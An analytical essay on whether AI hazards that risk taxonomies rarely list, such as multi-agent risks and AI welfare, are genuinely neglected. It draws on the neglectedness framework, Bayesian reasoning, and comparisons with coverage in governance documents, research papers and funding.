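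80,000 Hours accepts the point, but replies that low effort is a good sign only when others ignore a problem "for bad reasons". It thinks such reasons are common. The clearest is that other people do not value those who would benefit. Oehlsen, then managing director of Open Philanthropy, gave an example from animal welfare. By her figures, American shelters and rescue groups raise about $431 for each animal they take in, while farm animal advocates raise about one cent for each animal farmed. A difference in tractability is unlikely to explain a gap that size. AI welfare could be similar if AI systems can suffer, since they would have no votes or money to attract help, but whether they can suffer is the main point in dispute.

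The reply succeeds as a defense of the framework, but it means that anyone who calls something neglected has to show that spending on it is low and also give some reason to think that the low spending is a mistake.

Existing effort is hard to measure. Most progress against the causes of ageing, for example, probably comes from general biomedical research without ageing as a stated goal. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort and accounts for indirect effort in its estimate of solvability, because doubling a small dedicated effort achieves less when outsiders have already tried many of the promising ideas. It also assumes that even an obscure problem receives at least $1 million a year unless a thorough search shows otherwise, since some group is usually working on it. Researchers who find no work on an AI hazard could reasonably make a similar assumption.

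Some critics doubt that returns always diminish. A half-developed vaccine protects nobody, so the last part of the work may achieve more than the first. MacAskill and colleagues add that if progress is proportional to work, the next worker achieves as much as the average one, even in a crowded field. They suggest measuring "leverage" instead, which is how much easier progress is now than on average over the whole problem. 80,000 Hours maintains that diminishing returns are the norm across whole problem areas, and Cotton-Barratt argues from examples and theory that treating progress as logarithmic in the amount of work is often a reasonable first approximation. Assuming diminishing returns seems fair for a broad field such as AI security, but less so for a single research project that either works or doesn't.

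Another criticism is that the three ratios are redundant. Oesterheld (2017) notes in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* that under idealized definitions their product equals expected value, so the factors are no longer a rule of thumb. In the hazard example, if B received only $1 million a year instead of $100 million, the extra $1 million would double the effort, but if it still cut the harm by 0.1%, it would still save one life. B would look a hundred times less crowded and a hundred times less solvable, but the case for funding it would be the same. Wiebe would therefore merge the two ratios into one, the share of the problem that each extra dollar solves.

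Oehlsen's organization uses the three criteria as proxies when estimating cost-effectiveness directly would be too difficult or error-prone. An analyst who can directly estimate the effect of extra spending doesn't need to assess the three criteria first. Oehlsen finds tractability the hardest to judge, and many causes end up in a vague middle range.

People can also misuse the scores. In *Evaluation Frameworks*, Dickens (2016) objected to rating causes on each factor and adding the ratings, since the factors matter only through their effect on how much good extra work does. 80,000 Hours adds its scores, but on a logarithmic scale, where adding is equivalent to multiplying and two points represent a factor of ten. It considers a gap of three points or less a close call, so a calculated advantage of about thirtyfold may not be enough to decide between two causes. Coefficient Giving now gives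 significantly more weight to importance than to the other factors because it found that very large problems can offer better opportunities even when they are hard.

80,000 Hours warns that narrow, well-chosen problems tend to score better than broad ones. For example, malaria looks more pressing than global health because it is an especially promising part of that field. Narrow categories also tend to get lower coverage counts, so an advocate can make a hazard look both less covered and more deserving by defining it narrowly.

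### Four meanings of "neglected"

In the framework, "neglected" means only that few resources go to a problem, though Wiebe observes that in ordinary English it means improperly ignored. People often use the word in two further senses when discussing AI hazards, so it can have any of four meanings.

| Meaning | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Seldom listed | A low share of taxonomies that mention the hazard |
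| Seldom discussed | Few papers, news reports or debates about it |
| Seldom worked on | Few people and little money devoted to reducing it |
| Worked on less than is warranted | Extra work on it would prevent more harm than the same work does elsewhere |

Only the last is the kind of neglect that matters for deciding where work should go. The others can be evidence for it, but each can occur without the rest. Deskilling, for example, gets plenty of attention in the media but none in the conference papers that Chalkidis and Søgaard searched, and security engineers may spend every day on a fault that no taxonomy mentions.

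Oehlsen supplies a workable standard for "warranted." Her organization tries to fund the best opportunities in each area until the last dollar does as much good in one area as in any other. She compares malaria in sub-Saharan Africa, which killed 387,000 people under 20 in 2019, with cancer in high-income countries, which killed about 7,420. Preventive malaria drugs cost roughly $5 to $6.50 per child for a season. A grantmaker that followed her organization's rule might fund both but give far more to malaria. Childhood cancer would still not be neglected, because moving a dollar to it from malaria would save no more lives.

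By the same standard, a hazard can be on every official list and still be neglected. Lead exposure is among the best-documented hazards. The Global Burden of Disease, a worldwide study of what kills and disables people, attributed about 900,000 deaths to it in 2019, slightly more than to HIV/AIDS. Yet Oehlsen puts the relevant spending on lead at $10–15 million a year, against about $10 billion in philanthropy and aid for HIV/AIDS.

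There is also evidence that lead exposure is tractable, which matters because low spending alone would not show that the problem is neglected. In Bangladesh, where traders had been brightening turmeric with lead chromate, researchers and the government tested samples in markets, worked with suppliers and enforced fines. The share of contaminated samples fell from 47% in 2019 to zero in 2021. The problem may also be neglected for a bad reason, since more than 95% of the harm falls outside high-income countries. Oehlsen's organization had not completed its full cost-benefit analysis when she wrote, but the case that lead is neglected is strong, and adding it to another list would do little to help.

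Fire in the data centers that run AI models is the opposite case, seldom listed as an AI hazard even though many people work on it. A serious fire could kill staff and cut off hospitals that depend on the models, but none of the MIT scheme's 24 subdomains is devoted to fire. Writers on AI have little reason to list it, because building codes, insurers and fire departments were dealing with fires long before language models existed. To show that fire is neglected, someone would have to find a gap in the existing protection, such as a type of battery room that local codes do not cover, and show that closing it would prevent more harm than spending the same money elsewhere.

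## The argument from rare listing to neglect

People who call a rarely listed hazard neglected seldom write out their reasoning. In full, it has three premises:

1. If few taxonomies list a hazard, people who work on AI risk pay little attention to it.
2. A hazard that gets little attention also gets little research, law and money.
3. The hazard is serious and tractable enough to deserve more than it gets.

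Therefore, the hazard is neglected.

The conclusion follows, because a hazard that gets less work than it deserves is neglected by definition. But a coverage count is only partial evidence for the link between listing and attention, and no evidence for the other steps. Someone has to look at papers, statutes and budgets to find out whether attention brings research, law and money. Whether the hazard deserves more work depends on its expected harm and on what extra work would achieve, and both have to be estimated. Anyone who has done all this doesn't need the count, since the case for neglect would be just as good if every taxonomy listed the hazard.

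Whether rare listing shows neglect also depends on whose attention is meant. Taxonomies in the first version of the MIT repository mentioned 34% of the risk subdomains on average. FM magazine's *Research uncovers ‘critical’ knowledge gaps in AI governance* misreported this as companies, on average, "overlooking nearly two-thirds of the risk subdomains." Of the 74 documents now in the repository, 59 are peer-reviewed articles, preprints or conference papers. They record what their authors chose to classify, and a company can spend heavily on a hazard without publishing a taxonomy.

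Slattery and colleagues nearly state the missing premise when they discuss when risks arise. In their database, 62% of risks arise after an AI system's release and only 13% before it. They write that the right balance "would depend on empirical evidence about risk frequency and severity", which their review did not collect. They add that the imbalance may warrant attention because an excessive focus on released systems could hide threats from development, but we can't tell from the 62% whether the focus is excessive.

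They give better reasons for two of the rarest hazards. They expect multi-agent risks to matter more as AI systems interact more with one another, and they think AI welfare deserves attention until people can confidently rule out sentience in advanced systems. These reasons don't depend on the count, and they begin to support the third premise, but a full case would also need some idea of how much harm is likely and what anyone could do about it.

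### What can be said for the count

A coverage count carries some information about importance. Taxonomists cannot list everything that might go wrong, and the average document in the repository has only about 23 entries. Authors would probably leave out a hazard they thought trivial, so a hazard's inclusion suggests that somebody thought it worth mentioning.

Many such judgments should also be more reliable than one. An author who studies chatbots might forget about competition between AI companies, but 58 taxonomies lack an entry on competitive dynamics, and it is less likely that their authors all forgot it independently. Errors average out only if authors make them independently. If many authors start from the same earlier list, they will share its omissions.

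Both points weaken the argument from rare listing to neglect. If taxonomists are good at identifying important hazards, the ones they leave out mostly matter less, so a low count is a reason to doubt that a hazard deserves more work. An advocate who calls the hazard neglected has to believe that most taxonomists have misjudged it. They may have, but that needs an explanation. For example, the hazard may be too new for older lists, or it may mainly affect people whom taxonomists seldom meet.

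A more modest defense is that a gap in the lists is a reason to look more closely. Neil Thompson described the repository to ITPro as a "comprehensive checklist" that his team planned to use to find shortcomings in how organizations respond to AI risks. Looking up a hazard's count takes a minute, and a false lead might waste only a week of a researcher's time. This use of the count seems reasonable, provided that the researcher has other ways of finding hazards that are neglected even though they appear on most lists.

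### The mirror argument

One could also use the same counts to argue the opposite, that the hazards most taxonomists list are the most important, because taxonomists list the hazards they judge important and their judgment is sound.

A taxonomy records only whether its author thought a hazard worth including. Suppose all 72 taxonomies listed a fault that wastes a minute of each user's time every year, while only 36 listed one that could kill millions of people. The first would have twice the document share of the second, although even the authors who listed both would consider the second far worse. AI systems that pursue their own goals appear in 49% of taxonomies. Authors disagree about whether such systems could ever escape human control, and the 49% figure could reflect that disagreement rather than a shared view that the hazard is moderately important.

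Authors also list hazards for reasons other than importance, for example because readers expect them or they are easy to describe. Even an important hazard may already be getting enough work.

It is hard to argue both that frequently listed hazards are important, which requires taxonomists to judge well, and that rarely listed hazards are neglected, which requires them to have missed something. An advocate who switches between these arguments can make a case for any hazard, however often it is listed. Someone could consistently hold that taxonomists judge familiar hazards well and new ones badly, but would then have to show that the hazard in question is new. This is easier to show for multi-agent risks than for competitive dynamics, since people worried about arms races long before they worried about AI.

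### How much a rare listing should change someone's mind

Bayes' rule gives a way of working out how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. The evidence here is that few taxonomies list a hazard, and the belief is that the hazard is important, meaning serious and tractable enough to deserve substantial work. In terms of odds, the rule is:

odds after = odds before × (share of important hazards that are rarely listed ÷ share of unimportant hazards that are rarely listed)

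Nobody knows what shares of important and unimportant hazards are rarely listed, but invented figures show how the calculation works. Suppose there are 200 hazards, half of them important, and taxonomists are slightly better than chance at telling the two kinds apart, so that 40% of the important hazards and 50% of the unimportant ones are rarely listed.

| | Important | Unimportant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
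| Rarely listed | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Often listed | 60 | 50 | 110 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Before looking at the lists, someone should give a hazard even odds of being important. Learning that it is rarely listed multiplies those odds by 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, which lowers the probability from 50% to 44% (40 hazards out of 90). Learning that it is often listed raises the probability to 55% (60 out of 110). Both changes are small, so listing frequency is weak evidence about importance, and rare listing counts slightly against it.

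Rare listing can still be weak evidence of neglect, because neglect also depends on how much work a hazard gets. Suppose 70% of rarely listed hazards and 40% of often listed ones get little work, and these rates are the same for important and unimportant hazards. Then 28 of the 40 important hazards that are rarely listed get little work, as do 24 of the 60 that are often listed. These 52 hazards count as neglected, and they make up 26% of the 200.

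Of the 90 rarely listed hazards, 28 (31%) are neglected. A low count raises the probability of neglect by five percentage points, which is some reason to investigate a hazard, but more than two thirds of the rarely listed hazards are not neglected. A researcher who investigated only rarely listed hazards would also miss 24 of the 52 neglected ones.

Rare listing would be stronger evidence that a hazard is unimportant if taxonomists were better at telling important hazards from unimportant ones. If 10% of important hazards and 50% of unimportant ones were rarely listed, a rare listing would lower the probability that a hazard is important from 50% to 17%. To estimate the real shares, researchers would need a set of hazards whose importance they had established in another way, such as from measured harm.

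Omissions would also be stronger evidence of unimportance if the lists were independent. Suppose each taxonomist has a 60% chance of omitting an important hazard and a 70% chance of omitting an unimportant one. One omission lowers the probability that the hazard is important from 50% to 46%. Ten independent omissions lower it to 18%, because each multiplies the odds by six sevenths. If nine of the ten taxonomists copied the first one's list, the probability stays at 46%.

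An omission also means more when the hazard was within the author's scope. Of the repository's 74 documents, 13 deal with large language models, and an author who classifies the faults of a single model has little reason to mention what happens when many AI agents trade with one another. Readers currently cannot tell whether an author dismissed a missing hazard or never thought of it, so omissions would be even more informative if authors recorded which hazards they had considered and rejected, and why.

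All these improvements would make a low count better evidence that a hazard is unimportant, the opposite of what an advocate wants. The advocate could reply that taxonomists would have left the hazard out even if it were important, perhaps because the people it harms are not represented in the field. If so, the omission is almost no evidence either way, and the probability returns to about 50%. Raising it further would require evidence about the hazard itself.

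### Rarely listed hazards in laws and policies

The claim that attention to a hazard leads to laws about it is easier to test, because researchers have sorted more than 950 government documents into the same subdomains as the taxonomies. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) introduced this work, a pilot that the MIT team ran with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET maintains AGORA, an archive of laws, regulations, standards and similar documents about AI.

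According to CSET, the researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the whole collection. For each subdomain, the model gave a document a 1 if it did not mention the hazard, a 2 if it mentioned it briefly, and a 3 if its coverage was good, meaning that it described measures against the hazard in some detail, usually in a paragraph or more.

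In the pilot, the most covered subdomains were governance failure, security vulnerabilities and lack of transparency. The least covered were AI welfare, multi-agent risks and the devaluation of human effort (AI undercutting the economic or cultural worth of what people make). CSET said the results would help users see which risks governance strategies address or neglect. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports that the project had grown to more than 1,000 documents by April 2026.

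*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed counts for the 684 US federal documents in the collection whose last major activity was between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The table shows some of its results next to the document shares from the taxonomies.

| Subdomain | Taxonomies that mention it | Federal documents that mention it | Share of those federal documents with good coverage |
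|---|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks | 35% | 49% | 22% |
| Governance failure | 28% | 39% | 40% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 54% | 38% | 27% |
| Competitive dynamics | 19% | 37% | 16% |
| Compromised privacy | 57% | 27% | 26% |
| Lack of transparency or interpretability | 31% | 24% | 44% |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 13% | 43% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 49% | 6% | 26% |
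| Increased inequality and worse employment | 43% | 5% | 19% |
| Power centralization | 40% | 3% | 5% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 32% | 2% | 0% |
| Multi-agent risks | 7% | 1% | 11% |
| AI welfare and rights | 3% | 0% | none to assess |

Taxonomies and federal documents both mention multi-agent risks and AI welfare less than any other hazard. Nine of the 684 federal documents mention multi-agent risks, only one of them in any detail, and none mentions AI welfare. A reader who looked only at these two hazards would conclude that rarely listed hazards get little attention in law.

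The other hazards don't follow that pattern. Lack of transparency appears in 22 taxonomies and the devaluation of human effort in 23, but 163 federal documents mention transparency and only 16 mention devaluation, none of them with good coverage. Competitive dynamics, one of the hazards whose rarity surprised Slattery, ranks fourth among the 24 subdomains in federal documents. Unfair discrimination appears in the largest share of taxonomies but ranks only twelfth in federal documents.

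The rank correlation between the two sets of shares is about 0.24 across all 24 subdomains, and close to zero without AI welfare and multi-agent risks. (The appendix to the federal study lists the fraud and cyberattack subdomains with each other's descriptions, so the table omits both, but swapping the two hardly changes the correlation.) For most hazards, then, the number of taxonomies that mention a hazard does little to predict how many federal documents mention it. Attention may still lead to law in general, but if so, taxonomy counts are a poor measure of the attention that matters to lawmakers.

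### How far to trust the governance counts

The governance failure result is the least reliable. The subdomain is meant to cover regulation that is too weak or too slow, but nearly every government document describes governance, and a model can easily confuse the two. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the model's understanding of the subdomain is "not correct enough" to conclude that it is among the most covered. Hung and colleagues use a scoring rule that excludes documents describing governance structures without explaining how those structures might fail, yet the subdomain still ranks second. Leaving out governance failure raises the correlation only to about 0.3.

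Competitive dynamics may have a similar problem. Many American policy documents call for the country to win the AI race, and a model might count such a passage as a mention of the hazard even though it supports the race. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the model tends to overstate coverage in documents that contain governance-related language, and it treats the scores as a guide to broad patterns. The comparison between models and people also used a small sample of six documents. The Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* uses spot-checks to catch errors while a systematic validation study continues.

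Even if every document were classified correctly, the percentages would not measure how much protection the law provides. The 684 documents include proposals as well as enacted measures, and a narrow bill counts the same as a major executive order. AGORA also generally leaves out laws that apply to AI without being about it. A bank that uses an AI system to discriminate against borrowers can break lending laws that never mention AI, so the 13% figure for discrimination is a poor measure of how much law there is against it.

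Hung and colleagues met the same problem with industries. In a survey of 272 experts, the median rating for finance and insurance was "extremely vulnerable" in 17 of the 24 subdomains, yet in each of the seven risk domains, fewer than 30% of the federal documents mention the industry. Finance is among the most heavily regulated industries, and much of that regulation lies outside AGORA. The researchers therefore don't treat the gap as proof of weak oversight, but they think it deserves investigation because AI may bring risks that general rules miss.

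### Why governments cover some hazards more than others

The project's explanations for the pattern, such as regulators' familiarity with some of the hazards, have little to do with how harmful each hazard is. Hung and colleagues add that inequality, concentrated power and similar hazards raise questions about who should get what, and the affected groups are unlikely to agree on the answers. Multi-agent risks are new and technical, and it is not yet legally settled who is accountable when interacting agents cause harm. Hazards tend to get little coverage when their harm is indirect, builds up gradually or has no clear culprit. Officials may also hold back because they want to avoid duplicating existing rules or know that they lack technical expertise.

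Delay could also explain some of the gap. Several federal measures took more than a year to go from proposal to enactment, and one took 664 days. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that governance documents may neglect some hazards because hardly anyone discusses them yet. If so, AI welfare and multi-agent risks could be rare in both taxonomies and laws because they are new, and adding them to more taxonomies would not necessarily lead to more laws about them.

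*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a post on the EA Forum, scored 21 prominent laws, declarations and company policies on 29 types of risk, from 0 for no mention to 3 for enforceable provisions. The average score was 0.64. Alignment and control, which concerns keeping AI systems working toward human goals, scored 1.04, the highest of eight categories. By contrast, only 6% of the federal documents mention AI systems that pursue their own goals. Much of the difference probably arises because the post included company policies. Anthropic's policy scored 2.3 on alignment and control, compared with 1.3 for the European Union's AI Act.

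The post concludes that governance follows the abilities of existing institutions "as opposed to risk magnitude". The first half of that claim fits the MIT project's explanations, but the post did not score magnitude, so it cannot show that governance fails to follow magnitude. The post also infers that the least covered categories, such as economic and systemic risks, offer "the highest marginal return on new governance investment". This is the argument from low coverage to neglect, and it assumes the third premise. According to the post, dealing with these risks would require labor ministries, schools and welfare systems to act together through institutions that do not yet exist. The scores don't show whether new work in such a field could achieve a lot or would achieve very little for years.

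### Research and funding by hazard

Counts of research papers also agree only partly with the taxonomies. Chalkidis and Søgaard found that papers on AI safety at leading AI conferences rose from about 600 in 2022 (9% of all papers) to more than 2,000 in 2025 (12%). The largest group concerned "information hazards", Weidinger's term for leaks of private or sensitive information. Privacy is also near the top of the taxonomy counts.

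*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) analyzed the vocabulary of safety papers and found three prominent technical subjects: teaching systems to learn safely by trial and error, defending them against inputs designed to make them fail, and keeping them reliable in conditions unlike their training. These belong mostly to robustness, which 54% of taxonomies mention, and security, which only 35% mention. As in federal documents, security gets more attention in research than its frequency in the taxonomies would suggest.

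*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) looked at papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Safety and reliability accounted for 255 of 1,272 corporate papers (20%) and 438 of 3,140 academic ones (14%). The corporate work concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation. It included little on harms after release, and research on the safety of AI agents was notably absent. That absence fits the low taxonomy count for multi-agent risks, although AI agents have become much more common since the data ended.

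Such counts depend heavily on how researchers classify papers and where they look for them. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* had to count papers on flattering or persuasive models separately because its scheme had split them between alignment and other categories. *Whose Safety?* (2026) analyzed 69,290 papers from ten major venues over six years, and only 2.5% came from conferences on ethics and society. A hazard that mainly ethicists write about could dominate those conferences and still look rare in the total.

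*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, an analysis published on the forum LessWrong, found that funding and research "almost never arrive together". Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, received about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. In AI governance, money came ahead of publications. Grant totals exclude what companies spend on their own researchers, so interpretability is probably less underfunded than the comparison suggests. Still, the finding casts some doubt on the second premise, under which a hazard gains or lacks research and money together.

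Few funding figures are detailed enough to test that premise hazard by hazard. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorted by cause the 89 organizations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder, recommended for grants in 2025. AI received about 86% of the money and biological risks about 7%. The breakdown treats AI as a single cause, so it does not show how much went to multi-agent risks. If funders labeled their grants with the MIT subdomains, anyone could compare spending with coverage, as the governance project has done for law.

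## Who writes taxonomies and which hazards they choose

The share of taxonomies that list a hazard can change even if nobody's view of the hazard does. It will change if a different group of people starts publishing taxonomies, or if the same people write them for a different purpose. Authors may also leave out hazards that nobody knows how to fix, or hazards they could not be sued over.

### The authors of the counted documents

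Slattery and colleagues list the first author's employer and country for each of the 43 documents in the first version of the MIT repository. Universities employed 26 of these authors and companies employed 11, while the other six worked for governments, nonprofits or the United Nations. The employer labels are rough, since the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, is listed as a university.

Twelve of the documents came from the United States, eight from China, six from Britain and five from Germany. Google DeepMind supplied five of the six British ones. Brazil was the only Latin American country on the list, and no first author worked in Africa. The rule against documents in other languages probably explains part of this pattern.

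The list does not give the authors' disciplines, but their employers suggest a wide range. The employers include a German university of public administration, an institute for occupational safety, an Indian business school and the insurer Allianz. Of the most influential AI companies, only DeepMind and the Chinese company ByteDance had led any of the documents, although staff from OpenAI and Anthropic co-authored one DeepMind paper.

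Reports made up 4 of the first 43 documents (9%) but 11 of the 31 the team added later (35%). The hazards still rank in much the same order in the later documents, although the shift toward reports may have helped move some hazards in the middle of the table, such as overreliance.

### How the mix of authors changes a count

Suppose two communities write taxonomies. In the first, 90% of documents list a certain hazard, and in the second only 10% do. If the first community writes a fraction w of all the documents, the hazard's document share is:

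share = w × 90% + (1 − w) × 10%

If 90% of one community's documents list a hazard and 10% of another's do, the hazard appears in 50% of all documents when both communities write equally many. If the first community writes only a fifth of the documents, the share falls to 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. The hazard would seem to have lost almost half its support, although everyone still holds the same views.

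The mix of communities can also change how hazards rank. Suppose 40% of the documents in each community list a second hazard, so its overall share is 40% whatever the mix. The first hazard ranks above it when the communities write equally many documents, but falls below it when the first community writes less than 37.5% of them, such as a fifth.

No particular mix is correct. A plain count gives each community influence in proportion to how much it publishes, and a group that publishes more doesn't necessarily know more about which harms are worst. Reporting the 90% and the 10% separately would be more informative, because a combined share of 50% doesn't show whether the communities disagree sharply, as in the example, or agree, with half of each listing the hazard.

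### Safety researchers and ethics researchers

The best-known division among people who study harm from AI is between safety and ethics. Safety researchers focus on making systems reliable and controllable, including systems much more capable than today's. Ethics researchers focus on fairness, accountability and the harm AI already causes.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, estimated the sizes of the AI safety and AI ethics research communities. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. A language model then checked the matches, which left 6,442 papers. Of these, 2,874 (45%) matched only safety terms, 2,959 (46%) matched only ethics terms, and 609 (9%) matched both.

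Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the set, 83.1% of collaborations were between members of the same community. If authors had chosen collaborators without regard to community, the figure would have been about 50%.

That result probably makes the field look more divided than it is. Roytburg and Miller also report 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors. These reproduce the 83.1% exactly if the calculation leaves out every collaboration with an author whose papers match both safety and ethics terms. Specialists do mostly work with others in their own area, but authors who match both kinds of term make up 51% of the network.

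The near-equal split between safety and ethics papers doesn't carry over to taxonomies either, because the study left out journals, preprints and company reports, and only 8 of the repository's 74 documents are conference papers. Nobody has published a comparable breakdown of taxonomy authors, so w in the formula is unknown for taxonomies.

The two communities have reasons to list different hazards. Some ethics researchers argue that concern about unlikely catastrophes takes money and talent from work on harms that marginalized people already face. Some critics reply that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague to engineer into a system. Anyone who accepts one of these arguments has a reason to leave some of the other community's hazards off a list.

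Roytburg and Miller see the same division in policy documents. They note that UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics does not address long-term catastrophic risks, and they say the International AI Safety Report largely neglects bias and fairness. The second criticism seems too harsh, because the January 2025 edition they cite has a section on bias. Two examples are also too few to show how often such omissions happen.

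### Documents with different purposes

A document's purpose can affect which hazards it covers more than its author's opinions do. In 2023 Toby Shevlane of DeepMind led a paper on testing AI models for abilities that could cause extreme harm, such as skill at deception or cyberattacks. It covers 2 of the 23 subdomains in the first version of the repository. A 2024 review of the ethics of generative AI by Thilo Hagendorff, an ethicist at the University of Stuttgart, covers 14. Hagendorff set out to survey a whole field. Shevlane's team left out copyright and working conditions because they were outside the paper's scope, so the omission isn't evidence of how serious the team thought those problems were.

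A narrow document has little weight in the count, even on its own subject. The repository's description of dangerous capabilities relies on Shevlane's paper more than on any other source, but the paper adds only one mark to that row.

A taxonomy's purpose is hard to separate from the community that produced it. Of the 41 documents that the team could classify, nine have a form of the word "ethics" in their titles, and they cover an average of 9.3 subdomains. Another eight have titles about extreme risks, alignment or advanced AI, and they cover an average of 3.9. The average ethics document therefore adds more than twice as many marks to the table. If all eight documents in the second group listed a hazard and no others did, it would appear in only 20% of the 41 documents, about the same share as competitive dynamics has now.

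The eight broadest of the 41 documents supply 109 of the 319 marks (34%), while the ten narrowest, which cover four subdomains or fewer, supply 32 (10%). A researcher could reduce the effect of scope by leaving out the ten narrowest, but this wouldn't raise a very rare hazard's share much. AI welfare appeared in only one document, and even if that document were among the 31 that remained, the hazard's share would rise only from 2% to 3%.

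| First author's employer | Documents classified | Average subdomains covered | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 11 | 10.2 | 2–16 |
| University | 25 | 6.6 | 2–14 |
| Government, nonprofit or United Nations | 5 | 8.6 | 6–11 |

In these averages, company authors seem to take a wider view than academics mostly because of four long DeepMind documents, three of them led by Weidinger. Without them, the company average falls to 7.9. Weidinger's group wanted broad taxonomies and wrote several, and its employer may have had little influence on that.

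### Do authors list what engineers can fix?

Another explanation is that authors favor problems that someone can work on. Hagendorff (2020) made this argument about 22 sets of AI ethics guidelines in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*. Most of the guidelines called for privacy, fairness and accountability, and Hagendorff found it striking that these were problems for which "technical fixes can be or have already been developed". For example, engineers can measure whether a lending model rejects more women than men and then adjust it, but they have no comparable tool for low pay among the workers who label training data.

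One could argue further that engineers work on explaining models' decisions and protecting data because those are interesting technical problems. Ethicists then write about the same problems and give them a philosophical grounding, and the next set of guidelines repeats them. If so, the lists mostly reflect what the technical community was already doing.

Readers can check the claim against the 2019 preprint of *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, which includes a table of 22 issues in 21 guidelines. Hagendorff counted an issue only if a guideline discussed it explicitly in at least a paragraph, with an exception for very short guidelines. This is stricter than the test for a mark in the MIT repository.

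| Issue | Guidelines that discuss it, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Privacy | 17 |
| Accountability | 17 |
| Fairness, non-discrimination, justice | 17 |
| Transparency, openness | 15 |
| Safety, cybersecurity | 15 |
| Common good, sustainability, well-being | 15 |
| Human oversight, control, auditing | 12 |
| Explainability | 10 |
| Solidarity, inclusion, social cohesion | 10 |
| Diversity in the field of AI | 6 |
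| Protection of whistleblowers | 2 |
| Hidden costs, such as energy and low-paid labeling work | 1 |

Issues that are easier to express mathematically tend to appear in more guidelines. Hagendorff names accountability, interpretability, privacy, justice, transparency, and robustness or safety as the values easiest to express this way. The six matching issues appear in 15 guidelines on average, and the other 16 issues appear in about seven.

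But some issues don't fit the pattern that those with technical fixes appear more often. The common good has no obvious technical fix, yet it appears as often as transparency and safety. The three are also tied in the published version, at 73% each according to the summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. Explainability is a large technical field but appears no more often than solidarity. Accountability is at least as much a matter for courts and managers as for engineers, and counting it among the issues without technical fixes would weaken the pattern. Hagendorff judged which issues have technical fixes after seeing which were common. A fairer test would have left that judgment to someone who had not seen the counts.

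The pattern also doesn't show whether the concern or the technical fix came first. People may develop fixes for problems they already consider important. Several European countries passed data protection laws in the 1970s, about three decades before researchers introduced differential privacy, a mathematical method that adds noise to data to protect individuals. The concern about privacy therefore cannot have come from that fix. Almost all the guidelines suggested that technical solutions existed, but only two of the 21 contained any technical explanation. If their writers had chosen problems because engineers could solve them, more of the guidelines would probably have explained how.

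The later MIT counts fit the argument less well. The subdomains closest to Hagendorff's technical issues are unfair discrimination, unequal performance, privacy, security, robustness and transparency. They appear in 43% of the taxonomies on average, compared with 33% for the other 18 subdomains. Excluding AI welfare and multi-agent risks raises the second figure to 36%. Transparency, at 31%, ranks below inequality, concentrated power and environmental harm, none of which an engineer can fix alone.

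Mentions of environmental harm appear to have grown the most. Only one of the 21 guidelines Hagendorff reviewed discussed hidden burdens such as energy use, while 38% of the taxonomies mention environmental harm. The two collections contain different types of document and require different amounts of text for an issue to count, so the figures don't measure a trend precisely. Still, environmental harm became fairly common without a ready technical fix. An available fix probably makes a hazard more likely to appear on some lists, especially those written to design tests, but it explains the overall counts poorly.

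### Hagendorff's other explanations

In the preprint, Hagendorff also wrote that no guideline discussed existential threats from AI, perhaps because most of the authors were computer scientists and few came from philosophy. His claim about the guidelines is too strong, because the Asilomar principles, one of the 21, include a call for planning to reduce catastrophic and existential risks. But such risks were clearly less prominent than in the MIT collection, where 49% of the taxonomies list AI systems that pursue their own goals. One would expect that change if more safety researchers had begun to write taxonomies, but also if the authors had stayed the same and become more worried as AI improved.

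Hagendorff's explanation based on gender has less support. Women made up 37% of the named authors, and he argued that the guidelines reflected a typically male way of thinking about ethics, with too little about care and relationships. His main evidence was that three reports from AI Now, a research institute led by women, paid more attention to the social and ecological setting of AI. One of them was the only document to discuss hidden costs. But AI Now was set up to study the social implications of AI, so its three reports can't show whether the difference came from gender or from the institute's interests.

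### Companies and legal liability

Companies also have reason to list hazards they could be held responsible for. The corporate policies behind AIR 2024, the list by Yi Zeng and colleagues, include rules about what customers may do with AI products. Companies forbid uses such as fraud and making sexual images of children partly to protect themselves from legal action or scandal.

A rule about competition between AI companies or job losses across an economy would serve no purpose in the same policy, since no single customer could break it. Companies also don't currently face lawsuits brought on behalf of their models. A taxonomy drawn from these sources will tend to split liability-related hazards into many categories, even if some of them do little harm, and to give less coverage to harms that nobody has a legal duty to prevent.

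These lists also go out of date when the law changes. AIR 2024 appeared before the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which developers of the most capable models should assess the risk of losing control of them. Companies that sign the code now have a reason to write about that hazard even if their opinion of it hasn't changed.

Hagendorff suspected that companies also publish ethical principles partly to persuade legislators that binding rules are unnecessary. This motive would favor promises that a company can claim to be keeping. He also noted that no guideline discussed the influence of corporate money on AI research, including those written by academics, some of whom may depend on such money.

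His figures on breadth give this some support. The industry guidelines in the preprint covered 9.1 issues on average and the scientific ones 10.5. Without two very long documents from the IEEE, a professional association of engineers, the industry average drops to 6.8. However, Microsoft's principles were only 75 words long, and a list that short leaves out most issues for lack of space. The company documents in the MIT repository are mostly long research papers, and they are broader than the university ones.

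### How to tell the explanations apart

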